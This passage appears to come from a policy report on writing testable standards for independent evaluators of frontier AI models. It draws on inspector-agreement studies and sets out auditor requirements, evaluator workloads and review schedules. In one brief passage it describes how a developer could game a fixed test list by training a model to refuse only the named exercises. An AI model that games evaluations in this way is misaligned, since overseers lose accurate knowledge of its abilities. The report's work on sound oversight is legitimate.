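With wording B, the assessors agree on most cases, but they would have agreed on almost as many by chance. Wording A is probably better, though 50 cases give only a rough estimate, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.35 to 0.81 for A and −0.12 to 0.45 for B. Even A would be too vague for a decision as serious as withdrawing an evaluator's accreditation, since the assessors still disagree on one case in five.

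A committee should also try its draft on weak and borderline evaluations, because it will learn very little from good ones alone. Suppose each assessor passes 48 of the 50 cases and fails two, with no failures in common. They agree on 46 cases, or 92%, yet kappa is slightly below zero.

Two assessors can also agree and both be wrong. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) gives the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which produces the same wrong measurement every time. Two assessors who accept any signed checklist will agree perfectly. The committee should therefore plant defects in some of the records, such as a report describing transcript reviews that the logs show never happened, and check that both assessors find them.

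### Why more detail can reduce agreement

When Braithwaite and Braithwaite began studying nursing-home inspections, they expected assessors to agree more often about exact rules than about broad ones. In 1987, Australia introduced 31 broad standards, including one that called for a "homelike environment". To test whether inspectors could apply them consistently, the researchers had an experienced nurse join the government's inspection team at each of 50 homes. The nurse and the team rated the home separately before comparing their ratings.

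The consistency of the raters' total scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 before they conferred and 0.96 after. Even on the homelike environment, they gave the same rating, out of three possible, in 88% of homes.

The United States had more than 500 federal rules for nursing homes by 1986, and inspectors who visited the same home often cited different ones. In Tennessee, a second team that visited a day after the first cited only 25% of the rules that the first team had cited. In Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and recorded 437 deficiencies between them, but agreed on only 8%.

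Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched inspectors in the United States and Australia and concluded that the Americans had too many rules to keep in mind. The American inspectors repeatedly cited the rules they knew well and ticked "met" for many others without checking. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because its dietary problems looked too serious to examine in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of the same rules. The long list also gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which rule to cite for a problem, or cite several. Australian teams discussed all 31 standards and had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

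The contrast is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The Australian figure of 0.93 covers total scores, while the American percentages count only shared failures, which is a stricter measure. The Australian nurse and team also visited together. When pairs of American teams visited together in New York and Massachusetts, they agreed on 58% of deficiencies. And 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, so people already shared an understanding of what the broad words meant. Frontier evaluators have no such shared training and might interpret the same broad words differently.

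Restaurant inspections provide a cleaner test. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes a trial in King County, Washington, in which pairs of food inspectors visited restaurants together and scored them separately. Although the inspectors saw identical conditions and applied the same health code, they cited major items differently in 60% of inspections. According to Stanford Law School, they disagreed about how large a risk was and how the code applied to particular circumstances.

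The county had randomly assigned half its inspectors to these joint visits, which took one day a week for 16 weeks. Comparing scores made the inspectors more consistent and raised the number of violations they found by 17% to 19%, though large differences remained. The county then wrote guidance and ran training on the items that had caused the most disagreement.

A standard for frontier evaluators should therefore have few requirements, perhaps 20 or 30, each covering who, what, when and the other elements. The drafters should add more detail only where a trial shows that assessors disagree, and they should find out why. They should rewrite a sentence if assessors read it differently, and revise the list of evidence if assessors looked at different records. In the Australian study, these two causes were equally common.

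### Rewriting the demand for an external auditor

The White House accord requires an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether a company's safety controls are working, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The table turns this into a requirement that an assessor could check. The numbers are only examples.

| Element | In the accord and its deadlines | Testable version | Political choice |
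|---|---|---|---|
| Who | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | An organisation with at least provisional accreditation for the relevant tests, which got no more than 20% of last year's income from the developer and has sold it nothing else for two years | How much dependence to tolerate |
| What they examine | The company's controls | Every control against cyber, biological and chemical misuse, and against models breaking into other systems, for both released and internal models | Which dangers to cover |
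| What they do | Assess whether the controls work | Try to defeat each control, and trace a random sample of misuse alerts from first warning to final decision | How skilled and rich an attacker to assume |
| Evidence | Not stated | Test logs, alert records and a list of every request for access that the developer refused | Who outside the company may see it all |
| Pass mark | Not stated | 95% confidence that staff review at least 95% of alerts within 24 hours; at most a stated share of attacks succeed | How much failure to accept |
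| Date | Hire by 31 December 2026 | Report to the board within 120 days of signing, publish a summary 30 days later, repeat every year | Whether a release must wait for the report |
| Exceptions | Not stated | The auditor may withhold dangerous details, and may answer "cannot determine" with a reason | Whether a developer may release a model without a verdict |

The income limit is 20% because the stricter limits common in other fields would be unrealistic in a market with six main clients.

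The pass mark for alerts includes a confidence level because assessors could disagree about whether a sample meets a simple percentage. If staff reviewed 48 of 50 sampled alerts on time, one assessor would pass the developer because 96% is above the limit. Another could object that, with so small a sample, the true rate of late reviews might be as high as 14%. Under the wording in the table, the auditor would need a sample of at least 59 alerts with no late reviews. A system with a 5% rate of late reviews would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). To allow one late review, the auditor would need a sample of at least 93 alerts.

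The choices in the last column are political, and better drafting cannot settle them. An expert can estimate how often a safeguard fails and what it would cost to improve, but not how much danger the public should accept in return for a better model. A committee should label each number that depends on such a choice as political and name the people who chose it, or readers will mistake it for a scientific finding. At present, each of the six companies will make most of these choices privately when it signs its auditor's contract and writes its internal standards.

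### Are there enough evaluators?

A committee can start checking whether a requirement is realistic by estimating the work involved. Suppose 6 companies each release 4 models a year, and evaluators spend 30 person-days per model on each of 3 kinds of risk. That comes to 6 × 4 × 3 × 30 = 2,160 person-days a year, or about 10 full-time evaluators, which a field with a few hundred specialists could supply.

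But companies do not spread their releases evenly over the year. If 12 of the year's 72 assessments fall in the same window of 20 working days, the field needs 12 × 30 / 20, or 18 evaluators at once. Those evaluators also need the right skills, since a spare cybersecurity expert cannot fill in for a biologist.

Reported figures can replace some of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Reported figure | Result |
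|---|---|---|
| 3 kinds of risk | The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems | 2,880 person-days a year, or about 13 evaluators |
| 30 person-days per assessment | Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI: six people for four months, or about 520 person-days | One such project a year at each company takes about 3,100 person-days, or 14 evaluators |
| 20 working days | Under a week for Apollo Research and AISI with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues | At least 72 evaluators at once |

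Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others. Apollo's pilot is broader than a test of one risk, so its length can't directly replace the 30 days. The number of releases is still a guess.

The time allowed for testing makes the biggest difference to how many evaluators are needed. Fielding 72 evaluators for a week would require several organisations of Apollo's size to drop all their other work. Extending the window to the 20 business days that the EU code describes would cut the number to 18, and no training programme could close the gap as quickly. Companies could reduce the number further by telling evaluators their release dates months ahead.

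Developers have limited staff too. Charnock and colleagues point out that deeper access requires time from staff who know how to provide it securely, and that developers may not have enough of them. They suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate outside evaluations and that both sides use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

Cost is less of a problem for the largest companies. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, one limited audit a year at each of the six would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total. But the same audit could be a serious expense for a start-up. Desai argues that requirements should match the risk so that smaller developers can afford them.

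If there is still more work than evaluators can do, they can examine some models more lightly. AISI reports that France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision their results will inform and which results would change it. The institute recommends starting with light tests and going deeper where they find something. In the invented example, a five-day screening for all 72 assessments would take 360 person-days. A full 30-day assessment for the most worrying third would take another 720, bringing the total to 1,080, half the original figure.

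A quick test may miss an ability that better elicitation would reveal. The score that triggers a full assessment should therefore be low, and evaluators should fully assess a few randomly chosen models that scored below it. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much the screening misses.

More staff and money cannot make up for a missing method. For example, Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level is the only one that rules out deliberate deception by a developer, and it was not yet feasible in January. Requiring it today would be unrealistic, however many evaluators were available. A government could instead pay for trials of the missing methods and set a date for reconsidering the requirement.

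### How vague and exact duties fail

Lawyers distinguish principles, which set a goal, from rules, which prescribe an action. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. A principle might require that systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities with a particular protocol. Rules are clearer to developers than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they are more likely to go out of date as technology changes and to encourage box-ticking. The choice is a matter of degree, and the right degree can differ between requirements.

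A developer can satisfy a vague duty on paper by hiring an auditor to read its policies and report that they are "suitably designed". It is then hard to show that the developer broke its promise, even though nobody has tried to defeat a safeguard.

An exact requirement can fail as badly as a vague one. If a standard required evaluators to give each model 10 million tokens, they could comply and still badly underestimate what it can do, since AISI has seen performance keep rising up to 100 million. If the standard also named 50 hacking exercises, a developer could train its model to refuse those 50 but still help with similar attacks. A better rule would describe how to choose exercises and require an independent custodian to keep them secret and replace some every few months.

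Exact pass marks can also influence the assessor. After King County began posting ratings at restaurants, inspectors recorded fewer critical violations. Independent observers, who did not report to the restaurants, found no appreciable change in how safely restaurants handled food. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings probably made inspectors more lenient. The county also found no effect on food-borne illness in the first 18 months.

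An AI evaluator would face similar pressure, with much more money involved, if they knew that one more finding would turn a developer's public pass into a fail. The evaluator could publish measurements and let a separate body apply the pass mark.

A standard can combine a broad duty with an exact way to meet it. For elicitation, the duty might be to draw out the strongest performance that a capable user could realistically get. An annex would then require scores at three token budgets, with at least two harnesses. Evaluators who followed the annex could assume that they had complied, unless they had evidence that these tests were inadequate, such as a score still rising steeply at the largest budget. In that case, they would have to test further or report the score as a lower bound.

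### Is it too early for standards?

The Frontier Model Forum warned in August 2025 that methods for outside assessment were still evolving and that few organisations could do the work well. Someone who wanted to delay standards could add that nobody yet knows how closely test scores predict real harm, so a standard might officially approve the wrong measurement. Accredited evaluators would then be reluctant to try a better harness for fear of losing their accreditation, and scarce experts would spend their time on compliance instead of research. Europe's experience shows that ordering standards before methods exist can end in missed deadlines.

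This is a good argument against setting a score that counts as dangerous today, but it doesn't do much to justify rejecting all standards. The Forum wants evaluation science and longer-term standards to advance in parallel, even though its members would bear many of the duties and could benefit from delay. Waiting for comparable results before setting any standard would also be circular, because results are hard to compare partly for lack of standards. Evaluators need to at least report their budgets and harnesses in the same way before anyone can tell which methods work.

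Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They expect the requirements to become more rule-based over time. Their advice rests on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly;
- many safety practices are new;
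- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertain requirements.

They add that someone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

Starting with principles depends on close supervision, which frontier AI mostly lacks in the United States. Under both the accord and the Illinois law, developers choose who checks them. Without a competent supervisor, each developer can decide for itself what a principle requires, so the argument for starting with principles does not justify the accord as it stands. Until there is a supervisor, a few exact rules are more useful, especially rules that an outsider can check without much expertise, such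 as a deadline for publishing an auditor's report.

Standards would form even if a committee waited for better science. The six contracts due this December will set terms on scope, access and publication, and later auditors and developers are likely to copy them. If those terms are weak, a committee that waited would later have to replace practices that companies already find convenient.

There is little direct evidence on the timing of standards. Braithwaite and Braithwaite knew of almost no studies outside nursing homes that measured whether inspectors agree with one another. Europe's delay is one case, but it involved standards tied to a binding law, so it is weaker evidence about voluntary reporting rules, which a committee can correct within months.

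### Procedures first, thresholds later

Drafters can agree on how evaluators should work before they agree on which scores are too dangerous. Complete logs, for example, will be useful whichever theory of AI risk turns out to be right. A timetable might look like this:

| From | New requirements | What drafters should check first |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2027 | Keep full logs; report budgets, harness, refusals and denied access | Whether two assessors usually agree on which past reports comply |
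| January 2028 | Take proficiency tests; let a second team repeat part of each evaluation | Whether each kind of risk has enough evaluators |
| July 2028 | Apply common scores above which a developer must strengthen its safeguards | Whether different evaluators get similar scores for the same model |

The last date is late for a technology that changes this fast. In the meantime, evaluators can compare a model with the threshold in the developer's own safety framework, provided the developer published that threshold before the test. The dates should also be firm, and a government institute should have a simple interim threshold ready for July 2028 in case the committee has not finished.

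Every number in the standard should have a review date, perhaps a year after its adoption. Some events should bring the review forward:

- nearly every new model passes or fails a test, so the test no longer separates them;
- scores are still rising at the largest budget that the standard requires;
- two accredited evaluators get very different results for the same frozen model;
- a model causes serious harm of a kind that its evaluators had tested for and missed.

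The standard also has to specify what happens if the review date passes without a decision. If the number lapsed, its opponents could get rid of it just by blocking the renewal. If it stayed in force unchanged, evaluators might have to follow a rule that everyone knew was obsolete. A compromise would be to let each evaluator choose its own number after that date, as long as it is at least as strict as the old one and the evaluator explains the choice.

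Evaluations also need different timetables, because an annual audit of everything would be too infrequent for settings and more frequent than some policies need. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments for slow-changing things such as a company's governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tools would constantly monitor changes in settings and in the public model's behaviour.

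Finally, evaluators should be able to answer "cannot determine", but they should have to give a reason, because the right response depends on the reason. If the developer refused access, the answer should count against the developer. If the evaluator ran out of time, the developer should extend the evaluation. If no adequate method exists, neither side is at fault. The developer should still not claim that outsiders have confirmed its model's safety, and it should add stronger safeguards to allow for the uncertainty.

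Some evaluators might answer "cannot determine" to avoid upsetting a client. An accreditation body could detect this by comparing evaluators who had similar access to similar models. If one gives that answer in half its cases and the others rarely do, it is either too timid or not competent enough.

Drafters can also test this part of the standard with kappa by adding "cannot determine" as a third verdict. If each assessor passes 50% of cases, fails 30% and answers "cannot determine" for 20%, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. A low kappa would mean that assessors disagree about when the evidence is too weak to pass or fail a case, and the drafters would have to define that threshold more clearly before they let a release depend on it.
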